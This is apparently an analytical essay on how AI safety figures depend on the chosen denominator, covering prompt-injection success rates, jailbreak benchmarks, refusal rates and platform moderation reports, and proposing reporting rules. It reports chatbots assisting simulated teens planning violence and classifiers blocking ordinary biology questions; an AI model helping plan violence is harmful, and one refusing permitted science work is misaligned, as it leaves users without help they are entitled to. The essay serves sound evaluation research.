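Counting attempts instead of scenarios makes the zero look stronger than it is, because 10 attempts in one scenario are no more independent than several answers to one prompt. Anthropic made 10 attempts in each of the 129 scenarios, and treating all 1,290 as independent would give an upper limit of about 0.23%. Anthropic also got a zero when it ran Opus 5 without extended thinking, but that test used the same 129 scenarios, so the two runs can't be combined into 258.

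Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in one of 129 scenarios, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate reaches about 4%. The difference from Opus 5's zero could easily be chance. The results without safeguards are much better evidence that Opus 5 is more resistant, because attacks succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5.

The limit is even looser for the coding test on which Opus 4.6 scored 0%. If Gray Swan used 40 scenarios, as it did in later coding tests, attacks could still succeed in as many as 7.5% of similar scenarios, even though all 8,000 attempts failed.

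These limits apply only to the same kind of attacker, because the rule of three accounts for luck in choosing the scenarios but not for a better method of attack. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a 0% attack success rate on the original graphical-interface test. Anthropic's percentages fit a test of 14 scenarios. If so, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. When Gray Swan replaced the attacker with a stronger one, the new one succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 tries.

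## Refusals: by session, by task and by subject

An agent that refused to open any email would resist every attack hidden in one, but it would be useless for reading email. A low attack success rate is good only if the product still does harmless work. The refusal rate is meant to show whether it does, and it depends on the choice of denominator as much as attack success rates do.

When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the new safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. Outside testers soon got much higher figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected them. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI test AI models, and Agents' Last Exam is a test of long tasks for agents.

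| Where the rate comes from | What it is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in an index of 10 tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long agent tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

### What happens when a safeguard triggers

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. The difference is that classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen each request to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, and work on building frontier AI.

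In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests in place of Fable 5, and the app notifies the user. Anthropic (2026) explains in the system card that companies building on Fable 5 through the API get no answer by default, only a reason for the refusal. The "under 5%" figure therefore includes both cases where the user gets a somewhat weaker answer and cases where the user gets none.

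Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, the company was no longer sure this was enough, so it widened the rule to most biology and chemistry requests. It also prioritized coverage over precision to release the model sooner. If Fable 5's safeguards trigger more often than those on earlier models, the wider rule is probably the main reason, and the increase wouldn't be evidence that the classifiers had become less accurate.

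The system card also reports that the model has very low rates of over-refusal. This is compatible with Vals AI's result because the card describes how the model itself answers harmless prompts in areas such as Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing and political bias. When a biology student gets no answer from Fable 5, a classifier has usually blocked the question before the model could respond, and the over-refusal rate for other subjects doesn't show how often that happens.

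### How all four rates can be true

People use Claude mostly for subjects that the classifiers don't cover. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards trigger on 98% of cases about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and on 0.5% of everything else. The overall rate then depends almost entirely on the share of cases about those subjects.

| Share of cases on the covered subjects | Overall trigger rate |
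|---|---|
| 4% | 4.4% |
| 8% | 8.3% |
| 35% | 34.6% |
| 100% | 98% |

These four rates are close to the four published ones, and the hypothetical safeguards are the same in every row. The mix of subjects in ordinary sessions isn't public, but the explanation fits what the testers saw. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions, and Anthropic announced that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8.

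Longer sessions and tasks are also more likely to be counted, because a trigger at any step counts the whole case. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a trigger, a task with 43 steps would have a 35% chance of at least one. A test of long tasks can therefore show a high rate even if few of the steps are suspicious. Agents' Last Exam reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 partway through tasks after the safeguards flagged science questions, so both subject and length may have contributed to its 35% rate.

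For the same reason, the rate per request in ordinary use is probably well below 5%. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a trigger, a 5% rate per session would mean triggers on about 0.26% of requests. Real triggers are likely to cluster, since someone who asks one chemistry question often asks another, so the true relationship between the two rates could be quite different.

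Anthropic's figure also can't reflect how the public went on to use the model, because it comes from "early data" and appeared in the launch announcement. If scientists avoided Fable 5 after learning it wouldn't answer them, the rate would fall even if the safeguards stayed the same.

### What refusals do to a test score

Vals AI scored the questions that Fable 5 declined in two ways. In one set of scores, it sent each declined question to Opus 4.8 and counted that model's answer. In the other, it counted every refusal as a failure.

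| Test | With Opus 4.8's answers | With refusals as failures | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |

The change moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, but someone who looked only at the overall index would conclude that refusals hardly matter.

Assuming that Vals AI scored the same answers both ways, the two scores also imply that Fable 5 refused between 37.62% and 44.44% of the science questions. It answered 55.56% of them correctly, so it refused at most 44.44%. Opus 4.8's correct answers added 37.62 points, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.62%.

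Averaging across many tests only partly explains why the overall index fell so little. If GPQA Diamond were one of ten equally weighted tests, its fall alone would lower the average by almost 3.8 points. To lower it by only 0.22 points, GPQA Diamond would have to be one of about 170. The index must therefore give the test almost no weight or leave it out, and must contain few other questions that trigger the safeguards. The 0.22-point fall is a fair measure of the loss to someone whose work resembles the index, but a poor measure of the loss to a chemist.

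Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers toward Fable 5's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, the model refused 9% of the questions and still scored 53%, the highest score recorded at that point. If refusals had counted as failures, the score could have been as low as 44%.

A third approach is to exclude the affected tasks, as Agents' Last Exam did for some comparisons. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled without help, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The composite pass rate across both groups was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

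If the composite were a simple average over all tasks, those figures would imply that about 15% of tasks were diverted, not 35%. The evaluators probably weighted or grouped the tasks in some other way. Leaving tasks out also changes what the score describes, because the remaining test contains less science.

Evaluators could easily have missed the switch to Opus 4.8, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, showed it in a separate log and not in the answer. A tester who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work.

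The right scoring method depends on the purpose. A company using the API without a fallback gets no answer when a safeguard triggers, so refusals are failures for that company. Someone using the app gets Opus 4.8's answer instead, so the blended score is closer to their experience. Measuring what the underlying model can do requires a test without the classifiers, which only Anthropic and its partners could run.

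### Triggers and false alarms

The trigger rate counts every session the safeguards flag, including any in which the user was planning a cyberattack, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the safeguards flag.

Imagine two services with 10,000 sessions each. The safeguards trigger in 400 sessions on both, and they catch every case of misuse.

| | First service | Second service |
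|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | 4% | 4% |
| Flagged sessions that were misuse | 20 | 300 |
| Flagged sessions that were harmless | 380 | 100 |
| Precision | 5% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 3.8% | 1.0% |

Fable 5 is probably more like the first service, since few people plan cyberattacks and Anthropic warned that the safeguards would catch harmless requests. But the Fable 5 launch announcement didn't give precision or a false-positive rate, so readers can't calculate how many triggers were mistakes.

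They would also need to know what Anthropic counts as a mistake. Because the company chose to divert most biology requests, a classifier that diverts a student's question about cell division could be working as Anthropic intended. The diversion is correct if the classifier is judged on detecting biology, but it is a false alarm if the classifier is judged on detecting people who want to build weapons. A developer could truthfully report an error rate by either standard, and on biology questions the first rate could be near zero while the second was near 100%.

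By September 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it had reduced false alarms from the cybersecurity classifiers. A lower trigger rate alone wouldn't have shown that, because the rate would also fall if the classifiers missed more attacks or if fewer people asked about security.

An overall rate also doesn't show how unevenly refusals can be spread across customers. One of Fable 5's safeguards targets frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialised chips. Anthropic expected the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected. Suppose a safeguard like this affected 0.03% of all traffic, all of it from 0.1% of organisations. The overall rate would be the same if the affected traffic were spread evenly across every organisation.

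| Share of all traffic those organisations send | Share of their requests affected |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 3% | 1% |

In the first row, the safeguard would make the model close to unusable for some of those organisations, though almost nobody else would notice it. A developer would need to report the rate among affected customers as well as the overall rate, or give a distribution across customers, because one percentage can't show that difference.

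### Ten chatbots and requests for help with violence

When a request really is harmful, a refusal is usually the right response, so a low refusal rate is a bad result. The best-known test of 2026 was *Killer Apps*, published on 11 March by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against harmful content online.

The researchers posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, they ran 18 scenarios, covering school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of places of worship, and collected 720 responses. They tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Character.AI and Replika.

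In the CNN article that highplainsdem (2026) quotes in the forum post *'Happy (and safe) shooting!' AI chatbots helped teen users plan violence*, each conversation had four questions. The user first suggests a troubled state of mind, then asks about past attacks, a target and a weapon. CNN based its figures for how often the chatbots helped on the answers to the last two questions.

If each chatbot faced all 18 scenarios from both accounts, it had 36 conversations and gave 72 scored responses, which makes the total of 720 for ten chatbots. The published percentages fit this reading because each corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 72.

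According to Voronoi's *Research*, the researchers put each response into one of three groups. They labeled a response "assisted" if it gave actionable information that could support violence, "refused" if the chatbot declined to help, and "not actionable" if neither applied. The counts below are calculated from percentages in several reports of the study.

| Chatbot | Assisted | Refused | Not actionable |
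|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 72 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 44 (61%) | 27 (37.5%) | 1 |
| Claude | 22 (31%) | 49 (68.1%) | 1 |

CCDH's headline finding, that 8 in 10 chatbots typically assist would-be attackers, uses chatbots as the denominator. Each of the eight helped in more than half of its responses, so one that helped 51% of the time would count the same as Perplexity. The chatbots assisted in about 75% of responses overall, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. That average weights every chatbot equally, although far more people use ChatGPT than Replika.

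One chatbot can dominate an average like this. Engadget also reported that 12% of all responses discouraged violence, which is about 86 out of 720. Claude gave roughly 55 of those, discouraging violence in 76.4% of its responses. The other nine chatbots together did so in about 5% of theirs.

A chatbot can also discourage someone without refusing. Claude discouraged the user in 55 responses but refused in 49, so in at least six it warned against violence without refusing. CNN found a similar pattern in other chatbots, some of which expressed concern and suggested mental health support, then gave the location of a school or advice on firearms within the same short exchange. Counting warnings as successes would have made these chatbots look much safer.

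### Claude's refusals by response and by conversation

CCDH counts refusals by response. *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that reproduces the report's key findings, gives Claude's refusal rate as 68%, which is 49 refusals across the last two questions of 36 conversations. Counting by conversation produces a different figure. For example, the rate would be 92% if Claude refused at least once in 33 of the 36 conversations, which would mean it refused both questions in 16 conversations and one question in 17.

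| What counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that refused | 49 ÷ 72 | 68% |
| Conversations with at least one refusal | 33 ÷ 36 | 92% |
| Conversations with both questions refused | 16 ÷ 36 | 44% |

A report that Claude refused at least one question in 33 of 36 conversations (92%) could be true alongside the 68%. But the 92% would be the wrong figure for judging safety, because a user who gets the weapon advice and not the location has still received help. The number of conversations in which Claude refused both questions is more useful, but the published percentages show only that it is between 13 and 24 out of 36.

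By the same reasoning, the 22 responses in which Claude assisted must have come from between 11 and 22 conversations. Users therefore got some actionable help from Claude, the most cautious chatbot in the study, in somewhere between 31% and 61% of conversations.

With so few responses, small differences between chatbots may be due to chance. If the 72 responses were independent, Claude's refusal rate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The 14-point gap between Claude and Snapchat's My AI, which refused 54% of the time, is not quite large enough to rule out chance. The uncertainty is greater still because two answers in one conversation tend to be similar. Gizmodo described the findings as eye-raising but limited in their scope and statistical rigour. That criticism is fair for the middle of the ranking, but it does little to weaken the contrast between Claude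 and Perplexity, which refused nothing.

The definition of assistance matters more. CCDH's examples of practical help include ChatGPT giving high school campus maps to a user interested in school violence. A campus map is harmless when a parent asks for one, but it counted as a failure here because of what the user had written earlier. The study is therefore a good test of whether chatbots connect a request with the rest of the conversation, but a poor measure of how much dangerous knowledge they give out. Voronoi notes that not every response in the "assisted" group contained full instructions.

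The rates can't be applied to ordinary use either, because the researchers wrote every conversation to signal violent intent.

### ChatGPT's 37.5% and OpenAI's own scores

The Daily Perspective's *Chatbots Fail Teens Planning Violence, Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated news article, contrasted ChatGPT's refusal rate of 37.5% with the 100% of violent content that OpenAI supposedly reported blocking. The article doesn't name the OpenAI document or explain what the 100% is a share of.

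OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November while CNN and CCDH were testing, gives different figures. On its hard prompts, the two versions of GPT-5.1 produced safe responses 93.0% and 93.8% of the time for violence, and 93.4% and 91.8% for violent illicit behaviour. It reports 100% for "attack planning", but only on a separate test that combines text with images. A reporter might have taken the figure from that test, or from an older one on which OpenAI's models scored close to perfectly. In either case, the figure would not have covered all violent content in ChatGPT.

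The gap between roughly 93% and 37.5% is still large. A small part of it comes from a difference in numerators. OpenAI counts safe responses, which include harmless answers that don't refuse. Counting the same way in the CNN and CCDH test would add the one response that was not actionable, giving 28 out of 72, or 38.9%.

Other differences between the tests are harder to quantify. OpenAI built its prompts around cases that earlier models had handled badly, while CCDH wrote conversations in which the final questions could look innocent on their own. OpenAI's judge checks whether a response breaks the company's policy, while CCDH's researchers checked whether one could help an attacker. A campus map might pass OpenAI's check and fail CCDH's. If so, both rates could be right, and OpenAI's test would miss a kind of failure that many parents would care about.

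CNN and CCDH tested the finished ChatGPT product, logged in as a 13-year-old, with whatever extra protections OpenAI had in place. OpenAI usually runs its hard-prompt tests without those protections. This difference should have helped ChatGPT in the outside test, so it can't explain why the result there was so much worse.

After the study appeared, Google and OpenAI said that newer models had better safety features. OpenAI has since published scores on hard prompts for several generations of its Instant models, and the scores for violent illicit behaviour changed little across those generations.

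| Model | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 93.4% |

That doesn't refute OpenAI's reply, because these scores already failed to predict how ChatGPT would do in the outside test. Repeating the 36 conversations with a newer model would be a better check.

### Why each refusal rate needs the other

A program that refused every message would have a perfect refusal rate in the CNN and CCDH test. It would also get 100% on nearly every safety score in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card, because those scores measure only whether responses are not unsafe. A program that never refused would have a perfect record on harmless requests. Neither program would be worth using, and identifying both requires refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

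| Imaginary model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses nine requests in ten at random | 90% | 90% |
| Usually tells the two apart | 90% | 2% |

The last two models have the same refusal rate on harmful requests, although one model's refusals don't depend on what the user wants. Combining the two columns into a single accuracy score would bring back the problem. On a test with 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, the model that refuses everything would score 90%, and the much better model in the last row would score 90.8%.

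One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the testers used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all cybersecurity questions, which suggests that the safeguards block almost everything on the subject. The zero compliance rate is therefore evidence of strict blocking rather than good judgement about who is asking. Such strict blocking may well be the right choice for a powerful model, and Anthropic was open about making it.

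Developers already publish some results for harmful and legitimate requests together. Anthropic did this for Claude Haiku 5.5 on election requests, and the standard test set on OpenAI's evaluations hub covers both disallowed content and over-refusals.

Even a pair of refusal rates counts every response as either a refusal or an answer. If someone asks how a virus spreads between cells, a model might give a useful general explanation but leave out the laboratory steps that could make it dangerous. A refusal rate counts this as an answer, just like a full protocol. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model to give responses of this kind, which the company calls safe completions. The training aims to make the model as helpful as the safety policy allows, so OpenAI judges its output on safety and helpfulness instead of counting refusals.

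Plotting models by safety and helpfulness shows the trade-off between the two. Tightening a model's filters usually makes it safer but less helpful, so a new model that does better on both has gained from more than added caution. OpenAI reported such a result for GPT-5's reasoning model compared with the older, refusal-trained o3. The newer model was safer, especially on requests with both good and bad uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and its responses were substantially more helpful overall.

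A chart like this also depends on the choice of denominators. If a model gives 1,000 responses and 100 are unsafe, its average helpfulness could be calculated over all 1,000 or only over the 900 safe ones. Including the unsafe responses would give the model credit for helping people do harm. The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. Almost any model will answer requests about recipes and homework, so an over-refusal rate near zero on them means very little. Fable 5 would do well on those requests but badly on university biology questions.

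Harmless requests are most informative when they closely resemble harmful ones. CNN and CCDH could have asked the same questions about schools and weapons in 36 more conversations that began with the user mentioning a house move or a hunting trip. If Claude had refused 68% of those too, its caution would have come from the subject alone. If it had refused only 5%, that would have been good evidence that it was responding to signs of violent intent.

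## Reporting rules that would expose the choice of denominator

Publishing refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests side by side makes it harder for a developer to look safe by refusing everything. Similar rules would expose the other choices behind a rate, and developers could apply most of them to tests they already run.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Print the counts beside the percentage | A rate from 65 prompts looking as reliable as one from 65,000 |
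| Name the unit, the population and any exclusions | Readers mistaking a share of views for a share of posts, or messages for users |
| Explain how the cases were selected | Readers applying a failure rate on hard prompts to ordinary use |
| Give success at one try and at several | A low rate per try hiding how often a persistent attacker succeeds |
| Show results with and without safeguards | Filters hiding a weak model, or a test of the model alone overstating the risk to users |
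| Report missed harms and wrongful refusals together | A company improving one by making the other worse |
| Break averages down by subject and severity | Many mild improvements hiding a rise in dangerous failures |
| Report the judge's errors and a confidence interval | Judging mistakes or luck passing for a change in safety |
| Rerun the old model when the test changes | An easier test passing for a safer model |
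| Choose the main metric before seeing the results | A developer picking whichever denominator looks best |

Printing the counts takes almost no effort, and readers can use them to calculate the uncertainty and the size of any change. CONSORT, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials in medicine, already asks researchers to state how many patients from each group were counted in each result. For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, it also recommends reporting both the absolute and the relative effect. Under the same rules, Google's model cards would show the number of prompts and both models' violation rates beside each change.

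Choosing the metric in advance matters because one test can produce several truthful rates. Suppose a developer compares two equally safe models on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement. The developer would have a 40% chance of finding at least one false improvement to announce. Under the rule, it could still publish all ten results, but it would have to say which measure it had chosen beforehand. OpenAI did something similar when it registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before releasing the model.

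### One published figure, rewritten

Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards. Under these rules, the entry might read:

> Without safeguards against injection, professional testers' attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded in 406 of 1,290 attempts (31.5%). At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of 129 browser scenarios (63%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 71%). With safeguards and auto mode on, 1 of 1,290 attempts succeeded (0.08%), or 1 of 129 scenarios (0.8%, interval 0.02% to 4%). We selected scenarios in which the agent always saw the attack, so these rates do not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

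Readers can calculate all of these counts from Anthropic's percentages and the size of its test. The intervals treat each scenario as one trial.

The entry names auto mode because a result "with safeguards" depends on which safeguards the developer used. VentureBeat took a different figure, 0.5%, from the model's original system card. That rate would be six or seven successful attempts instead of one.

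A complete entry would also give the judge's error rates, the severity of the successful attacks and the share of harmless browsing tasks that the same safeguards interrupted. Anthropic had recently replaced its browser test with a harder one, so the entry should also include an older model's score on the new test. All of this would fit in a short table.

### What researchers have proposed

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they want to measure before they attack a model. Their definition covers what counts as success, which harmful goals the test should represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as whether the attacker can practise on the target. They liken comparing results from 392 tries with results from one try to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

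They also recommend checking that answering each test request would break the rules, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. Other researchers often can't correct an unfair comparison later unless the original team kept detailed records. Developers should therefore store the result of every attempt, even if they publish only totals.

A benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, applies several of these ideas. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first as written and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The same automated judge scored both sets of responses. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that the team calls the resilience gap.

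The benchmark includes the starting rates, so readers can calculate both the absolute and the relative change. The table shows four of the 11 categories. The counts come from the test's design, in which eight models each answered 24 plain requests per category.

| Category | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Absolute change | Relative to plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 of 192 (1.56%) | 16.67% | +15.11 points | 10.7 times |
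| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 of 192 (3.65%) | 17.85% | +14.20 points | 4.9 times |
| Hate | 34 of 192 (17.71%) | 21.79% | +4.08 points | 1.2 times |
| Sexual content | 39 of 192 (20.31%) | 17.67% | −2.64 points | 0.9 times |

The counts also show that the largest relative change, the increase for violent crimes, is based on little evidence. Even if all 192 responses were independent, 3 unsafe ones would be consistent with a true rate between 0.3% and 4.5%, so the increase could be anywhere from about fourfold to about fiftyfold.

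The overall gap of 7.57 points combines two very different groups of models. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of the larger models even gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. These models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have misread their answers. Maple and colleagues say they can't tell which from their results.

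The judge's published error rates show that, compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It can't have wrongly flagged safe responses that often in the benchmark itself, because it would then have reported at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if all of them were safe. The reported figure under attack was only 18.65%. The benchmark may have contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Developers can use error rates to correct a result only if they measure those rates on responses like the ones in the test.

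The gap for text models fell from 19.8 points in the previous version of the benchmark to 7.57 in the new one. Maple and colleagues warn that this fall isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Running some of the earlier models through the new version would have shown how much of the fall came from changes to the test.

The benchmark's grades depend on another choice of denominator. MLCommons grades a model "excellent" if its unsafe rate is 0.1% or less, and otherwise bases the grade on that rate divided by a reference model's. A model with an unsafe rate of 9% would be "good" if the reference model's rate was 7%, but only "fair" if it was 6%.

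### What the EU's platform templates revealed

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) already requires social networks in the EU to use common templates for the transparency reports that the Digital Services Act requires. Platforms must give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, with separate rows for each system, and justify their choice of indicators.

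The instructions for these rows don't define the denominators. They specify recall "for automatically removed content", which is confusing because recall also depends on the violations a platform failed to remove. Two companies could follow the instructions in good faith and use different denominators.

The largest platforms published their first reports in this format in early 2026, covering the second half of 2025. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission welcomed that people could now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. But a platform may remove more posts because it has more posts, more violations or stricter rules, so volumes alone don't show which platform protects its users better.

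*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight large social networks. Most of the networks reported high scores on every indicator, with some striking exceptions.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |
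| YouTube, advertisements | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% |

Suppose YouTube's three figures for users' content describe the same million items. About 10,800 would break the rules, and the software would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag about 3 others. It would still classify 98.92% of all items correctly, as would a program that never flagged anything, because nearly all the items are harmless.

YouTube may have calculated recall in some other way or measured only a small part of its moderation, so its 0.15% recall doesn't prove that it leaves up nearly all violations. Readers also can't compare Facebook's 52% with the leaked 3 to 5% for hate speech, because the 52% isn't specific to hate speech and may use a different unit. Still, a template that covered only accuracy would have hidden the low recall on both platforms.

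The regulation also requires these indicators for each official EU language, which would help show whether moderation works worse in some of them. Facebook and Instagram reported them for all 24 languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content.

Even the number of users can be an unreliable denominator. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Google said privacy limits on tracking people across devices could cause overcounting. If YouTube's true audience were 18 million, the true failure rate per user would be 2.6 times the rate calculated from the reported figure.

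Counts of moderation decisions also disagreed. TikTok reported about 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, but it had sent only 169 million of them to the EU's public database. For users' content on YouTube, the figures were 30 million and 0.17 million. Such inconsistencies were much easier to find because the templates had put the reports into a common, machine-readable format, which let Trujillo and colleagues make these comparisons at scale.

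### What AI laws and codes require

AI developers have no equivalent template for failure rates. The closest is the EU's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), though it concentrates on large-scale ("systemic") risks and requires developers to disclose far more to regulators than to the public. Developers who sign up must send the EU's AI Office all the evaluation results relevant to those risks and explain how they ran and scored each test. They must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers draw out the model's full capabilities.

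The AI Office also receives at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can help officials understand a test, but five are too few to establish that its judge is reliable. Even if the judge scored all five correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 45%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

The public gets only a summary, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. None of the code's reporting measures specifies a unit or denominator. The code's glossary mentions large samples and significance tests, but only as examples of how a developer might show that an evaluation is sound. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already left out key performance indicators and warned readers not to expect any in the final version.

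California's lawmakers called for "standardized, and objective reporting" when they passed SB 53, but the California State Assembly (2025) noted in an analysis that the bill didn't prescribe any standards for developers' disclosures. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that reported dangerous answers as a share of all conversations, and clearly labelled the figure, would probably comply. Readers could still learn almost nothing from that figure about what happens when someone asks for help with a weapon.

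Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can demand information from individual companies and seek penalties if they don't provide it. In October 2025 it sent notices to four providers of AI companions, including Character.AI, and in March 2026 it published a summary of their responses. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* describes these powers without specifying a denominator. But a regulator that sends such notices could ask every company for the same count over the same denominator, and could require regular updates.

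The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, has also written voluntary guidance. It recommends that AI developers publish how much abusive content and how many accounts they acted on, and how many reports they made to authorities. These are counts without denominators, like the child-safety figures that OpenAI already publishes.

The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* usefully encourages developers to separate the numerator into content their own testers produced and content that came from users. Suppose a company reports 1,000 items one year and 3,000 the next, but testers produced none of the first year's items and 1,800 of the second year's. The number from users rose by only a fifth, while the total tripled.

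### Objections to the rules

A company judged by one fixed rate may work on the rate instead of the product. For example, a social network could lower the prevalence of harmful content by getting people to watch more harmless videos. Reporting missed harms and wrongful refusals together makes it harder to improve the rate without improving the product. Developers can also replace the test prompts while keeping the metric's definition fixed, provided they run an older model on the new prompts. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret, partly so that developers can't tune their models to them. These measures reduce the incentive to game the test but don't remove it.

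Companies may also worry that raw counts would show rivals how much people use their products, but they can avoid this by reporting counts from a random sample. If a company reports 60 failures in a random sample of 200,000 replies, readers can calculate the rate and its uncertainty without knowing how many replies the service sent in total. They would need that total to estimate the overall number of failures, which matters for judging overall harm. Very large platforms in the EU already have to publish their monthly user numbers, so commercial secrecy is a weaker argument for them.

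Publishing some details could help attackers. The Tech Coalition advises companies not to reveal anything that offenders could exploit, and MLCommons withholds its attack prompts, its code and the models that make up its judge. MLCommons still publishes its rates, scoring rules and measured error rates, which suggests that most of the reporting rules, such as naming the unit or giving the count, carry little risk.

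Breaking results down by subject is riskier, since it could show a criminal which model is most likely to help with a particular weapon. MLCommons therefore publishes results for each category only as an average across all the models, and expects to keep doing so for indiscriminate weapons. For child sexual exploitation, experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to abuse, and MLCommons plans to publish them once it can include margins of error. Under SB 53, developers can instead redact sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redaction as far as security allows and keep the full version for five years.

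The rules require each company to name its unit, but companies don't have to use the same one because their products differ too much. A message to a chatbot isn't equivalent to a coding task that takes an agent all day, so a failure rate that counts each as one "interaction" would mean very little. Companies with similar products could also agree on a shared measure and publish it beside their own.

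Results from the same test may not be comparable if companies run it differently. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) reviewed 22 model and system cards and found that developers who report the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, so adding more explanation could make these differences harder to find. A standard table near the beginning, with the same columns for every test, would help readers more than additional text.

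The most practical worry is that developers who publish more get worse headlines. VentureBeat opened its comparison of prompt injection results with the 31.5% figure for Opus 4.8, which a reader could easily take as a sign that Anthropic's product was the least safe. VentureBeat argued the opposite, calling the figure "the one solid piece of ground" because OpenAI, Google and Meta had published nothing comparable.

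OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. That means the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. This increase would have made a dramatic headline too, but a score close to 1 looks reassuring. VentureBeat found no prompt injection rate in Google's safety documents for Gemini 3, so journalists had no unfavorable figure to quote.

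A developer that adopts the rules alone may look worse than competitors that publish only their best figures. One article can't show how much this affects companies' decisions. But if every developer had to report the same results, none of them would gain by leaving out an unflattering one, which is a good reason to make at least the basic rules compulsory.

### What developers can do alone

A developer could publish counts, name its units and explain how it selected cases in its next system card without anyone's help. It could also report results for several numbers of tries, results with and without safeguards, and separate rates by subject, as some developers already do. Rerunning older models and having people check the judge's decisions would take more work. In many cases only the developer can do this work, because nobody else has the old model or the original responses.

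Following the rules makes a rate easier to interpret, but outsiders still can't check it without information that companies normally keep private.

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The company chose its metric in advance | A dated plan held by a third party |
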